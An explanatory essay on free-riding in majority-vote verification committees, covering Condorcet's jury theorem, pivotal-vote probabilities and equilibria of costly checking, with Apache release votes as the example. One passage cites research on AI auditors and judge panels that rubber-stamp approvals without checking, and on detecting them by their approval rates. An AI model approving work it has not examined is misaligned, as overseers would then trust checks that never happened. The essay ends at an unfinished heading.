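# Free-Riding in Majority-Vote Verification: Committee Size, Deciding Votes and Unread Approval

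## What is majority-vote verification, and why might its members not check?

Majority-vote verification is a way of deciding whether a piece of work is sound. Several people or machines each vote to approve or reject it, and the majority decides. Software projects, hiring committees and panels of AI models that grade other models' answers all use some version of it. The usual argument for it is that a group makes fewer mistakes than one person. But checking takes each member time or money, while a correct decision benefits every member, including those who didn't check. In a larger committee, each member's vote also changes the outcome less often, and at some point reading the work before voting may no longer be worth the effort.

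The Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit body that publishes open-source software, votes on its releases. A release needs at least three binding votes in favour, and more in favour than against, so if only three members vote, all three have to approve. The Foundation's *release policy* requires members to do several things before casting a binding vote in favour: download the signed source code onto their own hardware, check it against the Foundation's requirements, validate the cryptographic signatures, compile the code and test it. Members who vote like this are verifiers, and together they form a committee. This work is called scrutiny, and the time and effort it takes is its cost, written c.

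Apache Cordova, one of the Foundation's projects, tells voters in its *Release Voting Guidelines* that more than three votes in favour bring no benefit, and advises, "Don't waste your time if a vote already looks in good shape." This is sensible for volunteers with other things to do, but a vote looks in good shape when other people seem to have checked, and those people may also have assumed that others had. Cordova's maintainers also ask everyone who approves a release to list what they did to gain confidence in it, which helps, at least when people answer honestly.

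The Foundation's rules have complications, such as allowing one veto to block a code change, so here is a simpler case. Three reviewers, Ana, Ben and Carla, vote on whether to merge a change into a program they all use. Two votes either way decide the outcome. Merging a defective change hurts all three, and each reviewer's stake is what they would personally lose.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for three reviewers instead of one goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern statement. A group chooses by majority vote between two options, one of them correct. Each member has the same probability p, above one half, of voting correctly. The votes are independent, so learning that Ben voted correctly doesn't change the probability that Carla did. Then the probability of a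 correct majority rises with the size of the group (for odd sizes) and approaches 1 as the group grows without limit.

Suppose p is 0.7, so Ana alone is right 70% of the time. When Ben and Carla join her, they overturn her decision only if they both vote against her. Both are right when she is wrong in 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 14.7%, of cases, and both are wrong when she is right in 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 6.3%. The committee of three is therefore right in 70 + 14.7 − 6.3 = 78.4% of cases. A committee of seven reviewers of the same quality is right in about 87% of cases, and a committee of thirteen in about 94%.

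Critics usually attack the independence assumption. Votes can be correlated even when reviewers don't talk to each other, because reviewers share evidence. If the description attached to the change is misleading, it misleads all three reviewers, and adding a fourth who reads the same description helps little. Partly for this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats the claim that huge groups are infallible as untenable, and the more modest claim that larger groups do better as the one worth defending.

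In Condorcet's theorem, p stays at 0.7 whether Ana is one of three reviewers or one of thirteen. But her accuracy presumably comes from reading the code, and if people on large committees read less carefully, p falls. A large committee can then do worse than Ana alone even if p stays above one half. Thirteen reviewers who are each right 55% of the time reach the right decision in about 64% of cases, compared with her 70%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises the possibility that members of large, anonymous bodies feel less responsible and make less effort. It also notes that a body can be too small to deliberate well. The theorem can't settle which effect is larger, because it doesn't include effort.

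### The pivotal vote

To see why effort might fall, look at the decision from Ana's side. Ben and Carla can vote in four ways.

| Ben | Carla | Result if Ana approves | Result if Ana rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| approves | approves | accepted | accepted |
| approves | rejects | accepted | rejected |
| rejects | approves | accepted | rejected |
| rejects | rejects | rejected | rejected |

Ana's vote makes a difference in the two middle rows and nowhere else. A vote that decides the result because the other votes are evenly split is a pivotal vote. On a nine-member jury the other eight would have to split four to four. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), a study of panels of three, five, seven or nine AI judges that score candidate solutions, makes the same point from the other direction: in an odd panel, switching one vote can alter the verdict only when the majority is a single vote. This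 follows from the arithmetic of majority rule and needs no data. (With an even panel the answer depends on how the rules break ties, which is why committees here have odd numbers unless stated otherwise.)

Ben and Carla split in two of the four rows, but the rows are not equally likely. If each votes correctly with probability 0.7, independently, they split in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of cases. Under the same assumptions, the other twelve members of a committee of thirteen split evenly in about 8% of cases. If Ben and Carla approve everything, they never split. Ana's influence therefore depends on the size of the committee and on what her colleagues are doing, which she can usually only guess.

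Pivotal votes also cause a second problem, which is easy to confuse with free-riding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a juror on that nine-member jury who has listened to the evidence and believes the defendant is guilty. Her vote matters only if the others are split four to four. But then four competent colleagues think the defendant is innocent, so innocence is likelier than she had thought, and she votes to acquit against her own reading of the evidence. One reply is that real jurors care a little about voting honestly, which is enough to outweigh the strategic calculation because the chance of being pivotal is small. That reply doesn't carry over to checking, because voting honestly takes the juror no extra effort, while compiling and testing a release might take an afternoon, and a member's sense of duty would have to be strong enough to justify that time.

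### Free-riding in a committee of three

Suppose that in the software case one change in five has a serious bug, and that scrutiny always finds it. If a buggy change goes in, each reviewer loses 100 units of whatever they care about. Scrutinising a change uses up 5 of those units, whatever the outcome. A reviewer who rejects a change must describe what is wrong, much as the Apache Software Foundation requires a technical justification for a veto, so nobody can reject without scrutiny. Ana therefore has two sensible choices. She can scrutinise the change and vote on what she finds, or she can rubber-stamp it, which means approving it without scrutiny.

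Which pays better depends on the other two:

- If neither Ben nor Carla scrutinises, both approve. Ana would lose the vote two to one on any bug she found, so scrutiny costs her 5 and returns nothing.
- If both scrutinise, they will reject a buggy change without her help. Scrutiny again costs 5 and returns nothing.
- If exactly one of them scrutinises, a buggy change splits them and Ana decides. Scrutiny saves her 100 in one case out of five, which is 20 on average, for an outlay of 5.

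Ana's best reply is the choice that leaves her best off, given what the others do. She should scrutinise if exactly one colleague does, and otherwise rubber-stamp. In an equilibrium, every member's choice is a best reply to the others', so nobody gains by changing alone. If no reviewer chooses at random, there are two kinds of equilibrium: either exactly two reviewers scrutinise and the third rubber-stamps, or nobody scrutinises and every bug gets through. All three scrutinising is not an equilibrium, because any one of them would do better to rubber-stamp while the other two scrutinise.

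When two reviewers check and the third does not, the third is free-riding, which means leaving the work to others while sharing the benefit. In this example that is efficient, because two perfect checks catch everything and a third would waste 5. If checks were imperfect, the missing one would matter. In the bad equilibrium, nobody checks and each reviewer loses 20 on average. Two checks at 5 each would prevent this loss, but a reviewer who starts checking alone is outvoted.

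A choice is strictly dominant if it gives a higher payoff than every alternative, whatever the others do. People sometimes call rubber-stamping "dominant" in such committees, but at a cost of 5 it isn't, because checking gives a higher payoff when exactly one colleague checks. At a cost of 25, checking gains a member only 20 even in that case, so rubber-stamping is strictly dominant. The group would still be better off with two checks, which would cost 50 in total and save 20 for each of three people, or 60. In general, the cost at which checking stops being worthwhile depends on the stake, how accurate checking is and how often a vote is pivotal.

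### From elections to committees

The economist Anthony Downs first made this argument about elections, in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (1957). He valued political information by what a voter gains from voting correctly, which is nothing unless that one ballot decides the election. In a large electorate, this is so unlikely that even a little effort to get informed outweighs the expected gain, however badly the wrong party would govern. He called the result rational ignorance. Downs also explained why voters stay uninformed even when they generally want an informed electorate. Its benefits are indivisible, meaning that a citizen enjoys them whether or not he gets informed, and he cannot bring them about alone.

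Downs allowed for exceptions, since a person may enjoy being informed, expect a very close election, or want information to persuade other voters or lobby the government. Reviewers who like reading code would fit the first exception, and a reviewer whose comments sway colleagues has a reason to read the code beyond the chance of casting the deciding vote.

A committee of three or thirteen is much smaller than an electorate of millions, and a 42% chance of casting the deciding vote is not negligible. Determining whether Downs's conclusion holds for such small groups requires a model, and such models began to appear in numbers from about 2003. In *Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem*, Mukhopadhaya (2003) addressed a dispute in American courts, where judges had called six-person juries inferior to twelve-person ones. Condorcet's theorem seems to support the judges, but Mukhopadhaya argued that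 jurors in the larger jury have less incentive to pay attention in court, so the larger jury may decide worse.

In the same year, Martinelli's *Would Rational Voters Acquire Costly Information?* (2003) separated two claims that are often attributed together to Downs. The weak claim is that individual voters put little or no effort into getting informed. The strong claim is that the election result is therefore no more likely than a coin toss to serve the majority. In Martinelli's model the weak claim holds, but the strong one can fail, provided that the first small piece of information takes almost no effort to get, because the vote combines the little that each of a great many voters learns.

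Martinelli's optimistic limit no longer holds when information has a fixed cost, one that a person must bear in full before learning anything. Koriyama and Szentes (2009), in *A resurrection of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, argued that information often has such a cost. A juror has to sit through the trial even if he ignores it. The Apache tester is in much the same position, since there is nothing to test until the code has compiled. Koriyama and Szentes also argued, however, that under certain conditions on the information, committees that are too large lose only a little. *Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (2025) adds a lobbyist who gives his own information to committee members, who can also acquire more themselves. Its main theorem favours handing the decision to the single most demanding member.

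### Incompetence and conflict of interest

A committee can merge a buggy change without any of its members free-riding. An incompetent reviewer puts in the full effort of reading the code but misses the bug. A reviewer with a conflict of interest wants the change merged whatever is in it, perhaps because she wrote half of it. Both are recorded as one vote to approve, just as a free-rider would be.

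The models separate these causes by assumption. Martinelli's model includes partisans, who favour one side whatever the facts. Like free-riders, they acquire no information, but they do so because nothing they might learn would change their vote. Koriyama and Szentes give all members identical interests and still find an incentive to free-ride, so free-riding doesn't require anyone on the committee to want a bad decision.

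In practice, one way to tell the causes apart would be to make the suspect the sole reviewer. A free-rider with enough at stake would start reading, because her vote would always decide the outcome. An incompetent reviewer would still miss bugs, and a partisan would still approve. Voting records alone are weaker evidence. *TRUST* (2025), a proposal for decentralised auditing of AI models' reasoning, describes "rubber-stamp free-riders", auditors who approve every segment. Because 70–85% of segments are correct, these auditors look fairly accurate while catching no errors. (In the software case, approving everything is right four times out of five.) The paper suggests identifying them by their approval rates, since honest auditors approve fewer of the harder segments, while rubber-stampers approve nearly everything regardless of difficulty. That should distinguish auditors who check from those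 who don't, but an auditor with an interest in approval would show the same pattern as a rubber-stamper.

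## How fast does the chance of casting the deciding vote fall as the committee grows?

If Ana's colleagues each vote correctly with probability 0.7, her vote decides the outcome 42% of the time on a committee of three and about 8% of the time on a committee of thirteen. Both figures come from a formula that uses the committee size, n, and the probability p that another member approves. A larger committee on its own reduces her influence modestly, but the reduction is far greater when p is close to 1, as on a large committee whose members approve nearly everything.

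(In the jury theorem, p was the probability of voting correctly. For a sound change that means approving, and for a defective one it means rejecting. The formula gives the same answer either way, because swapping p and 1 − p doesn't alter it.)

### The formula for independent votes

Ana has n − 1 colleagues. This is an even number, so call it 2m. Her vote is pivotal when exactly m of them approve and m reject. Take one such split, in which m particular colleagues approve and the rest reject. If the votes are independent, its probability is p^m × (1 − p)^m. Every other even split has the same probability, and there are C(2m, m) of them, which is the number of ways to pick m people out of 2m. The pivot probability, meaning the chance that a given member's vote is pivotal, is therefore

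C(2m, m) × [p(1 − p)]^m, where m = (n − 1)/2.

On a committee of thirteen with p = 0.7, m is 6. The other twelve members can split evenly in 924 ways, but each has a probability of only 0.21^6, so the chance of casting the deciding vote is 0.079. *To vote or not to vote* (Owen and Grofman, 1984) applies the formula to elections. *Voting with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim, 2016) applies it to committees whose members can pay for evidence before they vote.

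| Committee size n | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.420 | 0.095 |
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.265 | 0.014 |
| 7 | 0.313 | 0.185 | 0.002 |
| 9 | 0.273 | 0.136 | 0.0004 |
| 13 | 0.226 | 0.079 | 0.00001 |
| 101 | 0.080 | 0.00001 | below 10^−37 |

### The square-root rule

The p = 0.5 column falls slowly, and Stirling's formula shows how slowly. It approximates a factorial, m!, by √(2πm) × (m/e)^m. C(2m, m) is (2m)! divided by m! twice, and when Stirling's expression replaces each factorial, the powers of e cancel and 4^m/√(πm) remains. At p = 0.5 the other part of the pivot formula is 1/4^m, which cancels the 4^m. This leaves 1/√(πm), or in terms of committee size

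√(2/(π(n − 1))).

For thirteen members the approximation gives 0.230, close to the exact 0.226. For three it gives 0.564 instead of 0.5, so the exact formula is better for very small committees. The approximation is inversely proportional to the square root of n − 1, so a committee has to be about four times as large to halve the pivot probability. Owen and Grofman remark that this decline is much slower than one would intuitively expect. In an electorate of a million people who vote by coin toss, each voter still has about a 0.0008 chance of deciding the election.

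Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, trace the square-root rule to a 1946 paper by Lionel Penrose. Penrose measured a voter's power by how far the voter's chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half, and stated that this excess is half the pivot probability. A pivotal vote always wins. When the vote is not pivotal, the others have already settled the result, and a voter who decides by an independent coin toss agrees with it half the time. If P is the pivot probability, the chance of winning is therefore P + (1 − P)/2, which is 1/2 + P/2. On a committee of three coin-tossers, P is 1/2, so each member is on the winning side three times in four.

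Penrose, thinking of the new United Nations, argued that a nation's votes in a world assembly should be proportional to the square root of its number of voters. His work was largely forgotten. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, reinvented much of it in 1965 while criticising weighted voting, and the standard measure is now usually named after him. Banzhaf counted the combinations of other people's votes in which a given voter can change the result, and said he assumed nothing about how likely each combination was. Felsenthal and Machover object that without such an assumption he had no grounds for counting all combinations equally. Counting them equally amounts to assuming that everyone else votes by tossing a coin, and Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002) note in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* that most calculations of voting power assume this.

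Coin tosses are a strange model of verifiers, since a committee that approved half of everything at random would be useless. They are still informative, because p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5. If all Ana's colleagues vote independently with the same p, she can't be pivotal more often than the p = 0.5 column allows. (Colleagues who differ can leave her with more influence, as when only one of Ben and Carla scrutinises.)

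### When nearly everyone approves

For other values of p, Stirling's formula approximates the pivot probability as √(2/(π(n − 1))) × [4p(1 − p)]^m. The quantity 4p(1 − p) is less than 1 unless p is 0.5, and its exponent m grows with the committee, so the pivot probability falls exponentially. Under the exact formula, adding two members to a committee of n multiplies the pivot probability by 4p(1 − p) × n/(n + 1). At p = 0.95 the first factor is 0.19, so each additional pair of members reduces Ana's pivot probability by more than four fifths.

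In a large group, even a moderate lean greatly reduces the chance of casting the deciding vote. Owen and Grofman calculate that if each of 1,000 voters has a 60% chance of backing the favourite, a single voter's chance of deciding the election is on the order of 10^−11. They also offer an approximation in which the pivot probability falls exponentially with the square of the distance between p and one half. It works well near an even split but is unsuitable for committees that approve almost everything. For thirteen members at p = 0.95, it gives about 0.0018, some 170 times the exact value.

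How often members approve can affect Ana's pivot probability far more than committee size does. Going from three members to thirteen at p = 0.5 cuts that probability by a factor of 2.2, while going from p = 0.5 to p = 0.95 on a committee of thirteen cuts it by a factor of about 21,000. On a committee of three at p = 0.95, she has as little influence as on a committee of 71 at p = 0.5. But a high p reduces her influence far more on a large committee, so shrinking the committee helps most where approval is nearly automatic. At p = 0.95, going from thirteen members back to three raises the pivot probability roughly 9,000-fold.

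The chance of casting the deciding vote also depends on what people do when they don't check. In an election they can stay at home, and Owen and Grofman describe the resulting paradox that if all citizens decide voting is pointless, anyone who votes anyway chooses the winner. In the model that Bhattacharya and colleagues use, members must vote, and those who have bought no evidence pick each side with equal probability. If evidence points to the right answer 70% of the time, the pivot probability on a committee of seven is 0.185 when everyone buys evidence and 0.313 when nobody does. In both the election and the committee, a person who makes the effort has more influence when others don't.

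Suppose instead that Ana's colleagues mostly rubber-stamp. Each reads a buggy change with probability 0.05, finds the bug if they read, and otherwise approves, so each approves it with probability p = 0.95. If they read even less, p rises and Ana is even less likely to be pivotal. Once fewer than half of her colleagues' votes come from reading, each further drop in their reading gives her less reason to read.

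### Uncertainty about p

Ana probably doesn't know p. At the extreme, she might consider every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Her pivot probability is then exactly 1/n. *Correlation, Partitioning and the Probability of Casting a Decisive Vote* (Le Breton, Lepelley and Smaoui, 2016) shows this by averaging the pivot formula over all values of p. The average of p^m × (1 − p)^m is m! × m!/(2m + 1)!, and multiplying by C(2m, m) cancels everything except 1/(2m + 1), which is 1/n. Equivalently, the number of approvals among her colleagues is equally likely to be any of the n values from 0 to n − 1, and one of those values is an even split.

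This gives 0.077 on a committee of thirteen, a third of the coin-toss figure, and 0.0099 on a committee of 101, about an eighth. Good and Mayer (1975) derived the same 1/n decline from more general beliefs about p, as did Chamberlain and Rothschild's *A note on the probability of casting a decisive vote* (1981). In a large group the share of approvals is very close to p, so an even split requires p to lie in a narrow band around one half, and the width of that band shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The pivot probability is then roughly the density of Ana's belief at p = 0.5, divided by n.

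When that density is zero, the 1/n rule fails. If Ana is sure that p lies between 0.9 and 1, with every value in that range equally likely, her pivot probability on a committee of thirteen is about 0.00008, which is seven times the figure for p = 0.95 exactly but still negligible. Toby Ord's lower bound in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024) has the same exception. Ord assumes only that the probability distribution over vote shares has a single peak, and takes as inputs the number of voters and the underdog's chance of winning. He concludes that the chance of a decisive vote can't be much below 1/n unless the election is a foregone conclusion. This exception applies to a committee that approves everything.

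A high approval rate doesn't prove that a committee is like this, however. Suppose, as before, that one change in five is defective, and that each of Ana's colleagues approves 99% of sound changes and 79% of defective ones. Each then approves 95% of changes overall, but on a committee of thirteen, Ana's vote is pivotal for about 1.9% of defective changes, compared with 0.001% if her colleagues had approved 95% of changes regardless of quality. Catching bugs depends on how often the others approve defective work, which the overall approval rate can hide.

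### Votes that move together

When p varies from item to item, the votes are correlated, because a high p makes everyone more likely to approve that item. Correlation can raise Ana's influence, as in the example with defective changes, or reduce it. For example, if the others always vote as a bloc, they never split evenly, so her vote never decides the outcome.

Le Breton and colleagues study cases in between, where voters are divided into groups and each group has its own p, drawn independently at random from 0 to 1. For a committee of nine with three reviewers from each of three companies, the pivot probability is 0.273 if all nine vote independently by coin toss, 0.208 if each company is a group, and 1/9, or 0.111, if all nine belong to one group. Each reviewer approves half the time on average in all three cases.

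In large electorates, how fast the chance of casting the deciding vote falls depends on whether the groups grow. If they stay small, like households, the square-root rule still holds, but with a smaller constant. The chance is about 0.80/√n for independent voters, 0.69/√n for pairs and 0.40/√n for groups of ten. If the number of groups is fixed and each one grows with the electorate, the chance falls in proportion to 1/n, with a constant of 2.25 for three equal groups and about 4.5 for eleven. Kirsch (2006), in *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond*, likewise identifies independence as the assumption behind Penrose's law.

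Election data fit the square-root rule badly. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) tested it on American presidential elections from 1960 to 2000. If voters tossed coins, the winner's percentage margin in a state with n voters would be proportional to n^−0.5. The best fit was n^−0.16, so large states had only slightly closer results than small ones. The relationship between size and closeness was similarly weak in elections to American legislatures and in national elections in Europe. Gelman and colleagues conclude that the probability of a decisive vote falls roughly as n^−0.9, much closer to 1/n than to 1/√n.

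Their explanation is that opinion swings across whole regions and countries at once. To check it, they removed these shared swings by shifting each year's votes so that the national result was even, then assigning congressional districts to states at random. The margins in these artificial states shrank as n^−0.494, almost exactly the square-root rule. The experiment reported in *Standard Voting Power Indices Work* doesn't rebut this, because it tested how much bargaining power blocks of votes gave people in online chat rooms, not how often votes are close.

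It is hard to know how far the election results carry over to committees. Gelman and colleagues rely on an approximation for groups of more than about a hundred. Mulligan and Hunter, in *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote*, also find that one-vote margins become rarer as elections grow, except among the smallest American elections, where they become more common. For a committee of seven the choice of rule matters fairly little anyway: coin tosses give 0.313 and the 1/n rule gives 0.143, while independent members who each approve 95% of everything give 0.002. (In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, seven AI judges split four to three on 16.2% of items, which makes the average judge pivotal on about 9%, because only the four on the winning side can change the result.)

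### What one member's accuracy is worth

The pivot probability also measures how much the committee gains when one member gets better at judging. Let q be the probability that Ana votes correctly, and suppose that whether she is right is independent of whether her 2m colleagues are. If she is right, the majority is right whenever at least m of her colleagues are. If she is wrong, it takes at least m + 1 of them. Call these two probabilities A and B. The committee's accuracy is

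q × A + (1 − q) × B,

so raising q by a small amount raises the committee's accuracy by A − B times that amount. The difference between "at least m" and "at least m + 1" is "exactly m", so A − B is the probability that exactly half her colleagues are right. This is the pivot probability. Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses essentially the same difference to define voting power: the chance that one side wins if a person votes for it, minus its chance if that person votes against it.

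The expression is linear in q, so the result also holds for large improvements, provided the others don't change what they do. If Ana goes from 70% to 80% accuracy while Ben and Carla stay at 70%, the committee of three goes from 78.4% to 82.6%, a gain of 0.42 points for each point she improves. On the committee of thirteen, the same ten-point improvement adds only 0.8 points.

In the model of Bhattacharya and colleagues, a member without evidence is right half the time, so evidence of accuracy x raises the member's own accuracy by x − 1/2. The committee's accuracy rises by (x − 1/2) times the pivot probability, and the member weighs this gain against the cost of the evidence. A rubber-stamper approves everything, so she is right about every sound change and wrong about every defective one. For her the relevant measure is the detection rate, the probability that the committee rejects a defective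 change. If she switches to perfect scrutiny, the detection rate rises by exactly her pivot probability on defective changes.

If all n members improve by the same small amount, the committee gains n times as much as it would if only one did. In a committee of 101 members who are barely better than chance, a one-point improvement by one member adds about 0.08 points to the committee's accuracy, while a one-point improvement by all of them adds about 8. With members like these, a larger committee gains more when everyone improves but less when only one member does.

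So far Ana's stake has stayed the same as the committee grew, which is reasonable for a bug that hurts every user of a program equally. But if an employer pays a fixed bonus for a correct decision and splits it equally among the members, each member's stake is proportional to 1/n. Felsenthal and Machover complain that writers on voting power long confused influence over a decision with a share in a fixed prize. Here the two are separate, and Ana's incentive depends on their product. With coin-toss colleagues, her incentive falls as n^−1.5, so a committee four times as large leaves about an eighth of it. If her chance of casting the deciding vote follows the 1/n rule instead, her incentive falls as 1/n², and the same growth leaves a sixteenth.

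If the bonus is 300 units and a member's colleagues vote by coin toss, a ten-point improvement in accuracy is worth 5 units to that member on a committee of three and about half a unit on a committee of thirteen. If the employer instead paid each of the thirteen members 100 units for a correct decision, the same improvement would be worth about 2.3 units to each, but the total payout would rise from 300 units to 1,300.

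## When does scrutiny cost a member more than it returns?

Scrutiny pays for Ana if it adds more to her expected payoff than it costs her, and how much it adds depends on her chance of casting the deciding vote. Bhattacharya and colleagues use a standard model of this choice, in which all members are alike:

- There are two possible answers, each equally likely to be right. In the software case, half of all changes would be defective.
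- Before voting, each member can pay c for a check, which points to the right answer with probability x. The results of different members' checks are independent.
- Members who don't check guess, picking each answer with probability one half.
- Everyone has to vote, without talking to the others first. If the majority is right, each member receives M points, whether or not they checked. If it is wrong, they receive nothing.

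The model assumes that a member who hasn't read a change picks either answer with equal probability. This makes the model easier to solve, but real reviewers are more likely to approve a change they haven't read than to guess at random.

### The condition for checking

Since a check raises Ana's own accuracy from one half to x, it raises the committee's accuracy by (x − 1/2) × P, where P is her pivot probability. A correct decision pays her M, so the check is worth M × (x − 1/2) × P to her. She should check if this is at least c, or equivalently if

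(x − 1/2) × P ≥ c/M.

This assumes that Ana votes for the answer her check supports. Unlike the juror who acquits against her own reading of the evidence, she learns nothing from an even split among her colleagues, because such a split is equally likely whichever answer is right.

If x = 0.7 and M = 100, a check is worth 20 × P points. Someone who decides alone is always pivotal (P = 1), so a check is worth 20 points to her. If checking deducts 25 points, even she wouldn't check, because she would average 70 − 25 = 45 points by checking and 50 by guessing.

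On a committee, P depends on how often the others check. If each of them checks with probability s, each votes correctly with probability z = 0.5 + 0.2s, and z replaces p in the pivot formula. As s rises from 0 to 1, z rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and even splits among the others become rarer. A check is therefore worth less to Ana the more often the others check.

| Committee size n | Worth of a check if all others check | Worth of a check if no others check | Equilibrium at c = 5 | Equilibrium at c = 8 |
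|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.40 | 10.00 | all check | all check |
| 5 | 5.29 | 7.50 | all check | nobody checks |
| 7 | 3.70 | 6.25 | each checks with probability 0.669 | nobody checks |
| 9 | 2.72 | 5.47 | each checks with probability 0.372 | nobody checks |
| 11 | 2.06 | 4.92 | nobody checks | nobody checks |

The last two columns give the symmetric equilibrium, in which every member follows the same rule. Everyone checks if c is below the worth of a check when all the others check, and nobody checks if c is above the worth of a check when nobody else does. At a cost of 5, checking stops once the committee has more than nine members. At a cost of 8, it stops once there are more than three, and it only just continues in a committee of three, where a check is worth 8.40.

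### When members check only some of the time

On a committee of seven with a cost of 5, neither extreme is an equilibrium. If Ana's six colleagues all check, her own check is worth 3.70 and she would rather guess. If none of them do, it is worth 6.25 and she would rather check. In the symmetric equilibrium each member checks with a probability that makes a check worth exactly 5, which requires a pivot probability of 0.25. Six colleagues can split evenly in C(6, 3) = 20 ways, so

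20 × [z(1 − z)]^3 = 0.25.

Dividing by 20 and taking the cube root gives z(1 − z) = 0.232, so z is 0.634. Since z = 0.5 + 0.2s, the probability of checking, s, is 0.669. Economists call this a mixed equilibrium, because members mix two choices at random. Members don't have to randomize deliberately, because the incentives are the same if each member reads about two changes in three and the others can't predict which ones.

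If the checking rate moves slightly away from 0.669, it tends to return. If Ana's colleagues check only half the time, a check is worth 5.53 to her, so she should check. If they check 80% of the time, it is worth 4.52, so she should guess.

The committee in the mixed equilibrium is right 77.3% of the time, and its members average 73.9 points after deductions for checking. If they all checked every time, they would average 82.4.

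A more accurate check can make members either more or less likely to check. Bhattacharya and colleagues calculate that, at a cost of 8, making the check perfect (x = 1 instead of 0.7) raises the probability of checking from 0 to 0.447 on a committee of seven, but lowers it from 1 to 0.825 on a committee of three. A perfect check is worth 50 × P instead of 20 × P, but P falls because colleagues who make perfect checks always agree with each other. If Ben and Carla both check, Ana is never pivotal. The committee of three still becomes more accurate, going from 78.4% to 97.8%.

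Guha (2016), in *Secret ballots and costly information gathering*, studies the same game with perfect checks for juries that vote secretly and don't deliberate, as in Brazil. When the effort of paying attention equals a tenth of what a correct verdict is worth to a juror, the probability that a juror pays attention falls from 0.77 on a jury of three to 0.37 on a jury of seven and 0.08 on a jury of fifteen. On any larger jury with an odd number of members, the mixed equilibrium disappears and nobody pays attention.

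### Why everyone ends up worse off

Consider again a committee of seven with x = 0.7, but now with a checking cost of 8 points. If everyone checks, the committee is right 87.4% of the time, and each member nets about 79 points after the cost of checking. In the symmetric equilibrium, everyone guesses, the committee is right half the time, and each member gets 50 points.

All seven would prefer to be in the committee where everyone checks, but each has a reason to stop checking. If Ana alone stops, the committee's accuracy falls by 3.7 percentage points. She loses 3.7 points but gains 8 by not checking, so she ends up with 83.7, while each of her colleagues drops to 75.7. The same is true for every other member. Checking doesn't become worthwhile again after enough people have stopped, because as long as those who don't check guess, a check is never worth more than 6.25 points to the member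 who makes it, which is less than the 8 she gains by skipping it.

This is a social dilemma, in which each person does what is best for them and all of them end up worse off. It arises because Ana alone loses 8 points when she checks, but she receives only a seventh of the benefit. When nobody else checks, her check is worth 6.25 points to each of the seven members, or 43.75 in total. When the other six all check, hers still adds 3.70 points for each member, about 26 in total. Persico (2004), in *Committee Design with Endogenous Information*, describes information in such committees as a public good, which members supply less of than would be best for the group.

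Because all members share the benefit of a check, checking can be worthwhile for a committee even when it isn't for a person deciding alone. When a check costs 25 points, a person deciding alone guesses. But if all seven members of a committee checked at that cost, each would average 62.4 points, compared with 50 if they all guessed.

### A committee of seven in which three members check

If all seven members of a committee follow the same rule and checking costs 8, none of them checks. This doesn't rule out equilibria in which members follow different rules and some of them check.

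In one kind of asymmetric equilibrium, some members always check and the others always guess. Guha finds that when checks are perfect, there are equilibria in which a bare majority of the jury checks and the verdict is always right. On a jury of five, if a check costs a tenth of the value of a correct verdict, jurors average 94% of that value after the cost of checking, compared with about 85% in the mixed equilibrium. Bhattacharya and colleagues find similar equilibria for imperfect checks. On a committee of seven where a check costs 5, five members check and two guess. The fifth check is worth 5.08 to the member who makes it, but a sixth would be worth only 4.41.

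At a cost of 8 this arrangement doesn't help, since even the first check is worth only 6.25. But members who don't check don't have to guess. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla check and vote accordingly, while Dev and Elif always approve, and Farid and Grace always reject. The four fixed votes cancel out, so the majority of the three checkers decides the outcome, and the committee is right 78.4% of the time. This is an equilibrium if no member could gain by changing only their own behaviour.

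Two of Ana's six colleagues are certain to approve and two are certain to reject, so the six split evenly whenever Ben and Carla disagree, which happens 42% of the time. Checking is therefore worth 20 × 0.42 = 8.4 points to Ana and costs 8. If she stopped, her vote would be right half the time when it mattered, whether she guessed, always approved or always rejected, and she would be 0.4 points worse off overall. She should keep checking, as should Ben and Carla.

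Dev's colleagues include one member who is certain to approve, two who are certain to reject, and three checkers. They split evenly only if exactly two of the checkers approve, which happens 31.5% of the time. In that case, the rejecting check cancels one of the approving checks, and the remaining check makes approval right 70% of the time.

Now suppose Dev made a check of his own. If it favoured approval, he would approve, as he does anyway. If it favoured rejection, the evidence would stand at two checks against two, and neither vote would be better than the other. A check therefore can't improve his vote, and he would pay 8 for nothing. (Counting all the cases confirms this. If Dev checks and follows the result, the committee is right about 65.2% of sound changes and 91.6% of defective ones, which still averages 78.4%.)

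Dev could also change his vote without checking. If he always rejected, he would be right in 30% of the cases where his vote matters instead of 70%, and would lose 12.6 points. If he guessed, he would lose 6.3 points. Always approving is his best reply, and Elif is in the same position. The same argument applies to Farid and Grace, with approval and rejection swapped.

Each member's behaviour is thus a best reply to the others', so the arrangement is an equilibrium. The three checkers average 70.4 points and the four fixed voters 78.4, so all do much better than the 50 they would get if everyone guessed. The calculations would be the same on a committee of 101 with a checking cost of 8 points if three members checked, 49 always approved and 49 always rejected. At this cost, checking is impossible to sustain on a large committee only if its members can't divide up the roles.

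The fixed votes have to be predictable. If Dev, Elif, Farid and Grace guessed, they would split two to two only 37.5% of the time. Ana's check would then be worth 6.05 points, fewer than she gives up to make it, and even if all three checkers kept checking, the committee would be right only 68.6% of the time. Großer and Seebauer (2016), in *The curse of uninformed voting*, point out that a random, uninformed vote harms the rest of the group because it may override an informed decision. Dev's vote is just as uninformed when he always approves, but Farid's or Grace's vote reliably cancels it.

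### Why members rarely find such arrangements by themselves

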